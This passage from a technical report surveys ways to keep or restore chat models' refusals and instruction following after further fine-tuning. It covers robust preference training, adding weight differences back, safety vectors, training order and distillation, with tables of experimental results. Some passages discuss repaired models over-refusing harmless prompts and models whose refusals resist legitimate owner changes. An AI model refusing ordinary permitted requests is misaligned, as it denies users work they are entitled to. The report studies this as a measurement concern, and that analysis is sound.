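$Q$ stands for any model that a later update might produce, and $\rho$ limits its average KL divergence from the model in training, $\pi$. The worst such $Q$ has a familiar form:

$$Q^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(-r(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

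This is the formula for the optimum of preference training with the sign of the reward reversed, so the worst update shifts the odds towards replies that score badly. A larger $\rho$ corresponds to a smaller $\lambda$. In practice the developer chooses $\lambda$ directly, and the expected reward in the training objective gives way to

$$-\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

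When $\lambda$ is large, the FRPO objective is close to the average reward minus $\mathrm{Var}(r)/2\lambda$, which penalises variation in reward between replies. As $\lambda$ approaches infinity, FRPO becomes ordinary GRPO.

If a refusal scores 1 and compliance scores 0, raising the refusal rate from 95% to 99% improves the average reward by only 0.04. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the same change raises the FRPO objective from 0.58 to 0.82, which gives a much stronger incentive to eliminate the last few bad replies. The higher rate also helps later, because the update that lowered caution from 95% to 73% in the small model would lower it from 99% only to 93%.

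Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GRPO or FRPO on 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, which were included to discourage overcaution. They kept both methods at about the same distance from the starting model, and both reached similar safety scores. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or school mathematics. Afterwards, the FRPO models still refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models, and the difference was larger for Mistral. Mistral scored 56.2% on the mathematics after FRPO and 55.5% after GRPO, so the difference in refusals was not simply due to the FRPO models learning less.

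In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to solve mathematics problems, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 25,000 programming examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on the programming test MBPP+.

| Mathematics training | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | MBPP+ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
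| FRPO, λ = 4 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.5 | 73.4 | 53.6 | 61.8 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

With $\lambda = 2$, the model learned as much programming as the GRPO model and kept 22 percentage points more of its mathematical ability. It still lost 8.5 points, so FRPO reduces forgetting but doesn't prevent it. The best $\lambda$ differs between behaviours, and was about 0.2 for safety, where rewards varied much less. The researchers estimate the best value as the standard deviation of the reward divided by $\sqrt{2\rho}$, which reduces how much the developer has to search for it.

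FRPO's guarantee holds only for updates within the chosen distance. Most of Sabbaghi and colleagues' fine-tuning runs had a KL divergence of 0.02 to 0.3 per token, and above 0.3 the models stopped being helpful anyway. The method also protects only the behaviours that the reward measures. A model that keeps its refusals through fine-tuning may be harder to change when its owner has good reason to. When the researchers later used reinforcement learning to make the models more helpful, those with smaller $\lambda$ stayed safer but improved slightly less.

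FRPO takes no more computation than GRPO, but someone who downloads a finished chat model cannot change how its developer trained it. They could run a short round of FRPO before the first update, as Sabbaghi and colleagues did with released chat models, but they would need a reward model and suitable prompts. Replay can add further protection. The researchers had each model write new replies to 5% of the safety prompts and mixed those replies into the mathematics data. After training on this mixture, the FRPO model kept more of its safety reward than the GRPO model did.

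## Updating the base model and adding the chat model's weight difference back

Replay, penalties and careful selection of examples all limit what new text does to a chat model. Another route keeps the chat model away from the new text altogether. Developers of open chat models often release the base model too, and an owner who has both can continue pretraining the base model on the new documents. The owner then adds the difference between the chat model's weights and the old base model's weights:

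$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{updated}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{updated}}$ is the base model's weights after the update, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, usually 1 or 0.5. The calculation runs weight by weight and needs no example replies, reward model or further training.

The method builds on task vectors. Ilharco and colleagues defined a task vector as a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of the pretrained model it came from, as explained in *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023). Adding the vector to a model's weights can give the model the ability to do the task, and subtracting it can remove that ability.

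### A two-weight example

Suppose a model has two weights. The first is the log-odds of the preferred reply in the earlier example of undoing, and the second is the log-odds of the right name for a new product. The owner's text contains the preferred reply 20% of the time and the right name 90% of the time.

| Model | Weights | Preferred reply | Right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (−1.4, −4.6) | 20% | 1% |
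| Chat model | (2.6, −4.6) | 93% | 1% |
| Chat model trained on the text | (−1.4, 2.2) | 20% | 90% |
| Base model trained on the text | (−1.4, 2.2) | 20% | 90% |
| Updated base model plus the difference | (2.6, 2.2) | 93% | 90% |
| Updated base model plus half the difference | (0.6, 2.2) | 65% | 90% |

The weight difference is (4, 0). Adding it to the updated base model raises the log-odds of the preferred reply by 4, just as preference training did, so training the base model on the new text can't undo the preference. The owner also can't use the text to weaken a habit. If the text contained the preferred reply 60% of the time, the final model would give it 99% of the time.

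Adding the weight difference back protects less against forgetting. In the earlier model of caution, preference training left the weights at (3, 0). If the base model was at (0, 0), training it on ordinary prompts moves it to (0, −2), and adding the difference gives (3, −2). Training the chat model directly led to the same weights, which lowered caution on the risky prompt from 95% to 73%.

### When the two changes interfere

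Let $u$ be the change that the new text makes to the base model, $c$ the change that chat training made, and $f$ some output of interest, such as the log-odds of a refusal. The method relies on $c$ having the same effect on the updated base model as on the old one. For small changes, the discrepancy is

$$\big[f(\theta_{\text{base}}+u+c) - f(\theta_{\text{base}}+u)\big] - \big[f(\theta_{\text{base}}+c) - f(\theta_{\text{base}})\big] \;\approx\; u^{\top} H\, c$$

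where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $f$. In the two-weight example $f$ is linear, so $H$ is zero and the changes don't interfere. In a real network the discrepancy grows with the size of both changes, which makes a long update riskier. One reason to expect a small discrepancy is that chat training tends to move the weights very little. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) cites evidence that base and chat models have highly similar weights.

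The two models' weights also have to correspond one to one, so the architecture can't change. A new vocabulary changes the size of the layers that convert tokens into vectors and back. Huang and colleagues left those layers out of the addition when they had this problem with Breeze, a version of Mistral-7B for Traditional Chinese. With $\alpha = 0.5$ for the other layers, the resulting model scored 7.77 out of 10 on a set of general questions, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own chat model. The weight difference can't be calculated if the developer never published the base model.

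### A billion tokens of news

In *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with Llama 3 8B. They call the weight difference an "instruction residual". They collected about two million news articles published between December 2023 and September 2024, and trained both the base model and the chat model on 100 million, 500 million or 1 billion tokens from them. They then added the original weight difference to each updated base model.

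The table shows percentage scores before the update and after 1 billion tokens. IFEval is the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction, under strict marking. GSM8K appears twice because strict marking accepts an answer only in the expected format.

| Test | Chat: before / after | Base: before / after | Updated base plus difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 35.3 / 22.6 | 9.1 / 9.8 | 37.5 |
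| MMLU | 63.8 / 65.5 | 62.1 / 63.6 | 67.5 |
| GSM8K, any format | 75.1 / 68.0 | 49.6 / 47.1 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K, strict format | 75.0 / 55.4 | 49.2 / 39.0 | 49.5 |
| Average of all tests | 62.9 / 58.0 | 51.6 / 51.4 | 63.1 |

Jindal and colleagues describe the chat model's loss of instruction following as up to 10 points, but that figure is an average over a group of tests that also includes MMLU and GSM8K. On IFEval alone, the model lost 12 to 14 points, depending on which of the four scores is used, and about half of that loss came within the first 100 million tokens. Its MMLU score rose slightly, so a test of general knowledge alone would not have shown the loss.

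The update barely changed the base model's scores, partly because it had little instruction-following ability to lose. With the weight difference added, the updated model scored slightly higher on IFEval than the original chat model at all three update lengths. But its strict GSM8K score stayed 25 points below the original chat model's. On about a quarter of the problems, it reached the right number but wrote it in the wrong format. The chat model's habit of using the right format came from the base model, so adding the weight difference couldn't restore it after the update had damaged it.

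None of the tests covered the news, so the study doesn't show how much of the new knowledge survived the addition. The IFEval scores are also unusually low. Jindal and colleagues measured the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 35% to 55%, while *EstLLM* (Dorkin, Purason and colleagues, 2026) reports 81% for the same model. Jindal and colleagues may have given the prompts without the markers that chat software normally adds. The comparisons within their study are still useful, but they may not reflect how the models perform in normal use.

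The weight difference from one version can also be added to another version's base model. Adding Llama 3.1's difference to Llama 3's base model raised its average over all tests to 64.3, above the 62.9 of Llama 3's own chat model. The same method had almost no effect on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen models. Qwen 2.5's difference raised Qwen 2's strict IFEval score only from 14.1% to 14.2%, although it adds more than four points to Qwen 2.5's own base model. The two Qwen generations may be too different for the same change to work in both.

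### New languages, and whether refusals come back

A model can score well on IFEval and still comply with dangerous requests, and Jindal and colleagues didn't test refusals. Huang and colleagues did, in a study of adapting Llama 2 to new languages. They continued pretraining the 13-billion-weight base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They gave some versions SFT on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and replies, and they added the weight difference between Llama-2-chat and Llama 2 to some. For comparison, they also put Llama-2-chat through the Chinese pretraining and SFT.

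GPT-4 gave each model a score out of 10 for its replies to 80 general questions. The base model scored 6.1 with Chinese pretraining and SFT, 7.0 with Chinese pretraining and the weight difference, and 7.4 with all three. The chat model trained directly on the Chinese data scored 6.5.

To test safety, they used 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven categories, including insults, crime and privacy, and had GPT-3.5 judge the replies. They repeated the test on Chinese-LLaMA, a public model that other developers had adapted to Chinese. The table shows their results averaged over the seven categories and the share of replies in Chinese, both in per cent.

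| Model | Unsafe replies | Replies in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **Traditional Chinese model** | | |
| Chat model, pretraining and SFT | 7.9 | 99.9 |
| Base model, pretraining and SFT | 21.4 | 99.9 |
| Base model, pretraining and SFT, plus difference | 3.4 | 100 |
| Base model, pretraining only, plus difference | 6.1 | 62.6 |
| **Chinese-LLaMA** | | |
| Pretraining and SFT | 1.7 | 100 |
| Pretraining and SFT, plus difference | 0.6 | 48.1 |
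| Pretraining and SFT, plus half the difference | 0.4 | 100 |
| Pretraining only, plus difference | 0.7 | 20.9 |
| Pretraining only, plus half the difference | 16.2 | 99.9 |

The drop in unsafe replies from 21.4% to 3.4% is the best evidence here that the weight difference restores more than chat format. Both models had learned to chat from the SFT and both answered in Chinese, so neither chat ability nor language can explain the improvement. In the insults category, the rate fell from 66% to 7.5%. Adding the difference also left fewer unsafe replies than training the chat model directly, which is the comparison that matters most to an owner choosing between the two methods.

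The method works less well without SFT. With the full difference added, Chinese-LLaMA gave almost no unsafe replies, but about four-fifths of its replies were in English. Halving the difference brought back Chinese but raised the share of unsafe replies to 16.2%. The difference evidently carried both the safe behaviour and a tendency to answer in English, and a single scaling factor could not separate them. SFT in the new language avoided this trade-off, although in Chinese-LLaMA the SFT alone had left few unsafe replies for the difference to remove.

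A judge that sorts replies into safe and unsafe also counts vague or irrelevant ones as safe, so the figures in the table aren't refusal rates. Llama-2-chat had gone through both SFT and RLHF, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects on the safety of the replies.

Huang and colleagues found that adding the weight difference preserved English performance much better than SFT on Chinese did. Among 7-billion-weight models, Llama-2-chat scored 7.9 on the English version of the general questions, the model with Chinese pretraining and SFT scored 1.6, and the one with the weight difference scored 7.0. Their test of Chinese knowledge is uninformative because all the models scored between 26% and 27% on multiple-choice questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing if each question had four options.

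### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Dorkin and colleagues made the most thorough recent use of this method, adapting Llama 3.1 8B to Estonian. They continued pretraining the base model on 47.9 billion tokens, almost 48 times as many as in the longest update by Jindal and colleagues. The text mixed Estonian with English, code, mathematics and synthetic instructions. They then applied SFT and DPO before adding half of the weight difference between Meta's chat and base models, excluding the embedding layer. The table compares their results with those of Meta's chat model, in per cent.

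| Model | IFEval, English | IFEval, Estonian | GSM8K | TruthfulQA, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat model | 81.1 | 38.0 | 77.1 | 52.4 |
| Estonian model, no difference added | 75.3 | 51.7 | 72.0 | 36.6 |
| Estonian model, difference added | 81.7 | 61.4 | 77.3 | 36.4 |
| Pretrained on Estonian only, difference added | 66.9 | 48.1 | 48.7 | 29.9 |

The method can therefore work after a long update, at least when SFT and DPO come between the update and the addition. Adding the difference restored English instruction following and improved it in Estonian, a language that Meta's chat model handles poorly. In a blind comparison of two-turn conversations, Estonian speakers also preferred the model with the difference added on every measure, including grammar. TruthfulQA scores did not recover at all, so the method can restore one trained behaviour without restoring another.

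The result depends heavily on the state of the updated base model, as the last row shows. After pretraining on Estonian alone, the model with the difference added was still 14 points below Meta's chat model on English IFEval. Replaying English and code during the update evidently preserved something the weight difference relies on, although the mixed run was also longer. Results also vary by model family. Apertus 8B, a multilingual model, scored 78.1% on English IFEval in its original chat version, 66.4% after the Estonian training and only 71.0% with the difference added.

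Dorkin and colleagues did no safety testing, and they warn against assuming that their models inherit the original chat model's safety.

*GIFT* (2026) describes several relatives of the method. RE-Adapt adds the chat difference to base models trained on a specialist field, while ParamΔ and Fine-tuning Transfer carry it from one model version to the next. Shadow-FT works from the other side, training the base model and adding the resulting change to the chat model. When nothing is scaled, this gives identical weights:

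$$\theta_{\text{chat}} + (\theta_{\text{updated}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) = \theta_{\text{updated}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The choice matters only if the owner scales one of the changes. Scaling down the chat difference weakens the chat behaviour, and scaling down the update weakens the new knowledge. Shadow-FT's version is convenient with LoRA, which already stores the update as a separate set of matrices. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA* uses this version for Portuguese reports on well drilling by training an adapter on the base model and attaching it to the chat model. *GIFT* tries to reduce interference during training. It weights each token's loss by the chat model's confidence, so that the base model learns changes that fit the chat model better.

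*Soro* (2026), which describes a chatbot for Tajik, averages the weights of two models instead of adding a difference. Accuracy on Tajik tests was highest when the average was about 80% the Tajik model and 20% Gemma 3, Google's chat model. If both models come from the same base, averaging shrinks the Tajik model's changes to that base by a fifth, whereas adding a difference keeps them in full.

The same arithmetic can transfer skills other than chat. Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, took the weight difference that reasoning training had produced in a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and added it to a Japanese version of Qwen. The Japanese model's score on 30 competition mathematics problems in Japanese rose from 4 to 10. They ran the test once and counted any reply containing the right number as correct, which favours models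 that write long replies full of numbers.

### Repairing a chat model that has already lost refusals

Some owners find the damage only after they have fine-tuned the chat model directly. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed a repair called RESTA (restoring safety through task arithmetic). It adds a "safety vector" to the damaged model:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \gamma\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}})$$

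Bhardwaj and colleagues compute the vector by subtracting an unsafe but otherwise similar copy of the aligned checkpoint from the original. The chat model's difference from its base would be a poor choice because it combines safety with helpfulness. However, someone has to produce the unsafe copy, which is a drawback for an ordinary company. RESTA then adds the whole vector without selecting among the weights, and most of the experiments add it at half strength.

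They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets: Alpaca in English, Chinese and Hindi, programming exercises, and school mathematics. The table gives the average percentage of harmful questions that received a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4.

| Test and training method | Aligned checkpoint | After fine-tuning | With safety vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA, LoRA | 2.2 | 33.6 | 13.2 |
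| CatQA, all weights | 2.2 | 22.2 | 4.7 |
| HarmfulQA, LoRA | 1.5 | 18.2 | 5.9 |
| HarmfulQA, all weights | 1.5 | 10.6 | 1.5 |

These models could still hold a conversation after fine-tuning, so the improvement can't come from restoring chat format. HarmfulQA is the fairer test, since the researchers used some of CatQA's questions to construct the safety vector. Adding the vector restored safety almost completely in models whose weights had all been fine-tuned, and partially in those fine-tuned with LoRA. The researchers also tried randomly discarding 30% of the fine-tuning changes and enlarging the rest to compensate before adding the vector, but this helped only slightly.

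The repair had little effect on scores for the new tasks. In the LoRA models, accuracy on programming problems fell from 15.9% to 14.6%, and the other four scores fell by a point or less. In the models with all weights trained, no score fell by more than 0.6 points. Refusals recovered less well in other languages. On the Chinese version of CatQA, harmful answers from the LoRA models fell only from 55% to 38%, compared with 15% for the aligned checkpoint.

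Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, restore only selected weights. They run 256 harmful prompts through the aligned checkpoint and the fine-tuned model, and average the hidden states at the last token, two-thirds of the way through the network. The repair aims to make the two averages point in the same direction. For each weight $w_i$, the method calculates the gradient $g_i$ of the mismatch and considers restoring the weight only if

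$$g_i\,\big(w_i^{\text{tuned}} - w_i^{\text{aligned}}\big) > 0$$

A weight meets this condition if moving it towards its old value would reduce the mismatch. Of the weights that meet it, the method restores the old values of the 0.2% with the largest gradients, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds. It needs harmful prompts but no model answers to them, and 16 prompts worked about as well as 256.

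To protect the new task, the method checks performance on it after five rounds. If performance has dropped by more than 5%, the repair starts again, with a rollback step in each round that returns a fifth of the restored weights to their fine-tuned values. This step chooses the weights that matter most for the model's hidden states on prompts from the new task. In later rounds, the repair stops once the drop exceeds 5%.

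Across 125 fine-tuned models, the repair lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 33.3% to 1.7% and task performance by 2.9%. But the training data for 100 of those models included harmful examples, so most of the harmful behaviour did not come from ordinary fine-tuning. In the 25 models trained only on harmless data, fine-tuning had raised the average rate from 3.7% to just 4.7%, which left little to repair. The main exception was Mistral 7B, whose rate rose from 11.7% to as much as 21.3%. The repair then lowered its scores on the new tasks by 0.8 to 2.6 points.

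Yang and colleagues found that RESTA often matched their method on safety but reduced performance much more on three of their five tasks. They had changed RESTA's settings so that its vector covered more of the weights, which may explain why performance fell so much more than in the original experiments. They also found their method more effective than further training on refusals, although Guo and colleagues had reduced unsafe answers to zero with 10 to 50 safety examples.

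A low rate of harmful answers could also mean that the repaired model refuses too much. In Gemma 2B, the average hidden states for harmless and harmful prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.81 before fine-tuning and 0.97 after the repair, where 1 means they point the same way. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a gain, because the repaired model rejects some harmful prompts that the original accepted. But it may also reject harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Tests of writing database queries or summarising conversations wouldn't reveal that, and neither would the benchmarks that Bhardwaj and colleagues used. So even if performance on the new tasks drops only slightly, a repaired model may not still answer ordinary questions.

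## Running preference training again, or distilling from the earlier checkpoint

A model's owner can retrain the lost behaviour instead of restoring it with weight arithmetic. One option is to update the base model and then repeat all of post-training (everything after pretraining). Another is to give the updated chat model a short new round of preference training. A third is to distil from the aligned checkpoint, which means training the updated model to match the earlier version's output probabilities. Repeating post-training needs the most data, while distillation needs only prompts because the earlier version replaces human comparisons and a reward model.

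### Repeating the whole of post-training

New documents can't erode preference training if the model is trained on them first, but repeated post-training is only as good as the data the model's owner has for it. The sentence-encoder experiments favoured this order, and Dorkin and colleagues used it for their Estonian version of Llama. Before they added the weight difference, their model followed English instructions less well than Meta's own chat model.

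Few owners have the original developer's data. Thinking Machines points out that teaching chat behaviour on top of new knowledge often requires proprietary data and reward models, which many organisations outside the leading laboratories can't afford to replicate. Developers do tend to publish the order of their training stages, however. For example, *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) notes that the chat versions of Llama 3 and Phi-3 went through SFT and then DPO.

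An outsider can copy the outline of these training recipes but can't fully estimate the computing time and data they require. Qwen's technical report, as quoted by Thinking Machines, gives the computing time for the last stage of training a reasoning model but not for the stage before it. DeepSeek did not specify how many prompts it used to train its own version of Qwen3-8B.

### Why put safety training last

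In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect of order by training the base version of Llama-2-7B on a capability task and a safety task, in both orders. The capability tasks were school science questions and two sets of common-sense questions. The safety tasks were recognising toxic statements about demographic groups (ToxiGen), answering questions without relying on stereotypes (BBQ), and responding well after someone objects to an offensive remark (SaFeRDialogues). Every task had 2,261 training examples.

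The table gives the percentage points lost on the task that came first, averaged over the three capability tasks.

| Safety task | Capability lost when safety came last | Safety lost when capability came last |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 3.1 | 16.3 |
| BBQ | 8.4 | 34.6 |
| SaFeRDialogues | −0.2 | 2.8 |

Scores fell more on the safety task than on the capability task in all nine pairs. Part of the difference may come from the starting scores, which were 91% to 98% on the safety tasks and 61% to 77% on the capability tasks. One capability task used yes-or-no questions and had a starting score of 61%, so its score could fall only about 11 points before reaching the 50% expected from guessing.

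Ung and colleagues suggest that safety training ends at a sharper minimum, where a small change in the weights raises the loss more. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the first task's loss and $\rho(H)$ is its largest eigenvalue, a later change $\Delta\theta$ raises that loss by roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(H)\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

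Sharpness explained 85% of the variation in forgetting, but there were only six tasks, and none involved refusing a request. The model also had no preference training.

The case for putting safety last holds even if safety isn't unusually fragile, because no later stage follows to erode it, and most capabilities in this study survived the final stage well. When Ung and colleagues returned to the safety task after the capability task, 5% of the safety data (about 113 examples) nearly restored the original score. Guo and colleagues needed even fewer examples to restore refusals.

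### What a short new round can damage

The small model of caution shows how a short round of safety training can make a model too cautious on ordinary prompts. Training on ordinary prompts had left its weights at $(3, -2)$, which lowered caution on the risky prompt from 95% to 73%. Suppose the owner now trains on risky prompts alone until caution is back at 95%. A risky prompt has both features, so training raises both weights equally, to $(4, -1)$. The model then opens 27% of its replies to ordinary prompts with a caution, up from the 12% it had learned from the earlier training.

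Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, measured this kind of interference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran two rounds of DPO, each with a different objective, and checked the first objective after both rounds. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, their margin is

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

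where $\pi_0$ is the model before either round. They also counted the pairs with a positive margin. A share of 50% is the neutral level, which the original model has by definition.

| Dataset | First objective, then second | First objective after round one: margin / share | After round two: margin / share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.73 / 66% | 0.23 / 55% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 0.93 / 67% | 0.71 / 61% |
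| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.05 / 86% | 3.78 / 80% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.93 / 66% | 0.72 / 57% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.62 / 67% | 1.23 / 57% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 14.07 / 96% | 16.93 / 96% |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions, then honesty | 8.20 / 85% | 15.11 / 88% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instructions | 5.33 / 82% | 13.11 / 84% |

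A later round of DPO can therefore weaken an earlier preference, but it doesn't always. On HH-RLHF, the margin for helpfulness fell by 69% after harmlessness training, while the margin for harmlessness fell by 24% when the order was reversed. On UltraFeedback, where the two objectives reward similar replies, the second round strengthened the first preference. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average margin for helpfulness doubled but fewer pairs had a positive margin, so large gains on some pairs must have hidden losses on others.

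After the first round, which trained for harmlessness on HH-RLHF, the model preferred the helpful reply more strongly than the original model did on only 38% of pairs. A short safety round meant to restore refusals should therefore include comparisons that reward helpful answers to harmless requests.

Bhandari and colleagues found little sign that the two objectives pushed the weights in opposite directions. The gradients were almost at right angles, although the researchers measured them only five to eight times per run. They also scored fixed replies instead of having the models write new ones, so a 69% smaller margin doesn't mean that replies became 69% less helpful.

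### Alternating the two objectives

In the small model, the owner can remove the extra caution by training on ordinary prompts again, which moves the weights to $(4, -2)$. Another safety round moves them to $(4.5, -1.5)$, where caution on ordinary prompts is 18%. Each further pair of rounds halves the remaining error, and the weights approach $(5, -2)$, which satisfies both datasets. Switching between the objectives at every step reaches the same weights without the large swings.

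Fernando and colleagues turned this idea into a method called ALRIGHT. They define the goal as a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\lambda\, L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

At each step, ALRIGHT takes a DPO step with probability $\lambda$ and an SFT step otherwise. The average step follows the gradient of the weighted sum of the two losses, and the distance from that sum's minimum shrinks roughly as $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. For some datasets, DPO followed by SFT provably stays a fixed distance from that minimum, however long each stage lasts. The proofs cover a simplified model in which only the output layer learns, and they don't show how common such datasets are.

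Adding the two losses together at every step has the same goal but raised running time by up to 58%. Alternating between them needed little more computation than training in sequence. A variant called MAXRIGHT trains on whichever objective is currently further from its best value, after weighting.

The researchers trained the base version of Llama-3-8B with LoRA on human comparisons and on Alpaca prompts answered by GPT-4. They then had GPT-4 Turbo compare the models' replies with reference replies. The table gives percentages for three values of $\lambda$.

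| Method | Win rate: λ = 0.25 / 0.5 / 0.75 | MMLU: λ = 0.25 / 0.5 / 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 57.2 / 65.6 / 59.4 | 73.2 / 72.8 / 72.7 |
| Both losses at every step | 81.9 / 84.2 / 88.4 | 73.5 / 73.4 / 72.3 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3 / 85.8 / 87.3 | 74.7 / 72.7 / 75.5 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 / 86.1 / 83.8 | 72.4 / 73.4 / 74.2 |

The gain in win rate is large. The paper also claims consistently better MMLU scores, but ALRIGHT scored slightly below sequential training at $\lambda = 0.5$, as did MAXRIGHT at $\lambda = 0.25$. The experiment combines two kinds of training in a base model, so it doesn't show how well alternating between them would protect a finished chat model.

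Alternation is similar to replay, except that the old examples are comparisons and the model is trained on them with DPO. Like replay, it can only reach a compromise when the two objectives conflict on the same prompt, and $\lambda$ determines which compromise.

### On-policy distillation, step by step

An owner without comparisons can use the aligned checkpoint as a teacher. In the method that Thinking Machines describes, the updated model is the student, and training repeats four steps:

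1. The student writes replies to a batch of prompts. The default is 64 prompts with four replies each.
2. The teacher processes each reply and calculates the probability it would have given to every token. It doesn't write anything, so one pass is enough.
3. Each token $y_t$ receives the score $A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$.
4. A reinforcement learning step makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

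Suppose a user has asked for a reply without commas. At one point in the reply, the student gives a comma 60% probability and "and" 40%, while the teacher gives them 1% and 99%. The score is $\ln(0.01/0.6) = -4.1$ if the student writes the comma and $\ln(0.99/0.4) = 0.9$ if it writes "and". The average, weighted by the student's own probabilities, is −2.1, which is the negative of the reverse KL divergence.

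The objective is therefore the preference-training objective with the reward removed and the aligned checkpoint as the reference model. Thinking Machines notes that switching to distillation can take a one-line change in software that already has a KL penalty. The student does best on these prompts by matching the aligned checkpoint exactly. It keeps its new knowledge only because the prompts don't cover it. If a prompt required a new product's name, and the student gave that name 90% probability while the teacher gave it 1%, the name would score −4.5 and training would start to remove it. The owner should therefore keep questions about the new knowledge out of the distillation prompts.

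Each token's score reflects only the choice of that token, not what follows from it. Thinking Machines shows this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the student did the arithmetic without accounting for the melting. The teacher gave low probability to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the wrong answer at the end, which followed from that reasoning.

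Scoring every token also makes learning faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning, which usually gives one score to a whole reply. Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics with 70 steps of reinforcement learning, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the original model in fewer than 10 steps. Qwen reports that on-policy distillation raised a model's score on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920. These comparisons measure reasoning, not how much compute it takes to restore refusals. Distillation also requires a teacher that already has the skill.

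### Restoring the company assistant

The best-documented use of the method on an updated chat model is with the assistant described at the beginning of this report. Thinking Machines tested the assistant's knowledge with questions about the company's internal documents, and its instruction following with IFEval.

| Model | Company knowledge | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
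| After 70% documents and 30% chat data | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Replay data usually comes from the model's own pretraining text, but the company had no access to Qwen3's. Instead, it had Qwen3-8B write new replies to prompts from Tulu 3, a public chat dataset. Replies from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved chat behaviour less well, so similarity to the original model seems to have mattered more than the strength of the model that wrote the replies.

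The company also varied the proportion of chat data. The model learned more about the company when the mixture contained more documents. At least 30% chat data was enough to keep most of the instruction following, but even 100% didn't keep all of it. The IFEval score fell during training with every mixture. When the learning rate declined steadily to zero, the score levelled off and then recovered, but never fully. With LoRA, the model learned less about the company and still lost instruction following.

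For the repair, the original Qwen3-8B served as the teacher, again on Tulu 3 prompts. The repaired model scored close to the original on IFEval and more than twice as high on company knowledge. Chat data accounts for 34 of the 38 points between 45% and 83% on IFEval, and distillation for the other four. The reported repair starts from the model at 79%, so it doesn't show whether distillation could restore the one at 45%. With IFEval's 541 prompts, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the remaining two-point gap from the original could easily be chance.

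The model's score on the company knowledge test rose by five points during distillation, although this stage used no documents. Thinking Machines attributes the gain to positive transfer between chat ability and the knowledge test. The model may already have stored some facts that it could not express well in an answer.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) found a less complete recovery in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They applied the same repair to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after SFT on new skills, and it restored only part of the lost performance on six general benchmarks. Their SFT data contained no replayed chat, which may explain the difference.

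### Why saved samples from the old model are not enough

A simpler method would be to have the aligned checkpoint write replies once, then save them for SFT. Thinking Machines tested the easiest case by training Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered replies to Tulu 3 prompts. Although these replies already reflected the model's behaviour, training on them lowered its IFEval score at every practical learning rate.

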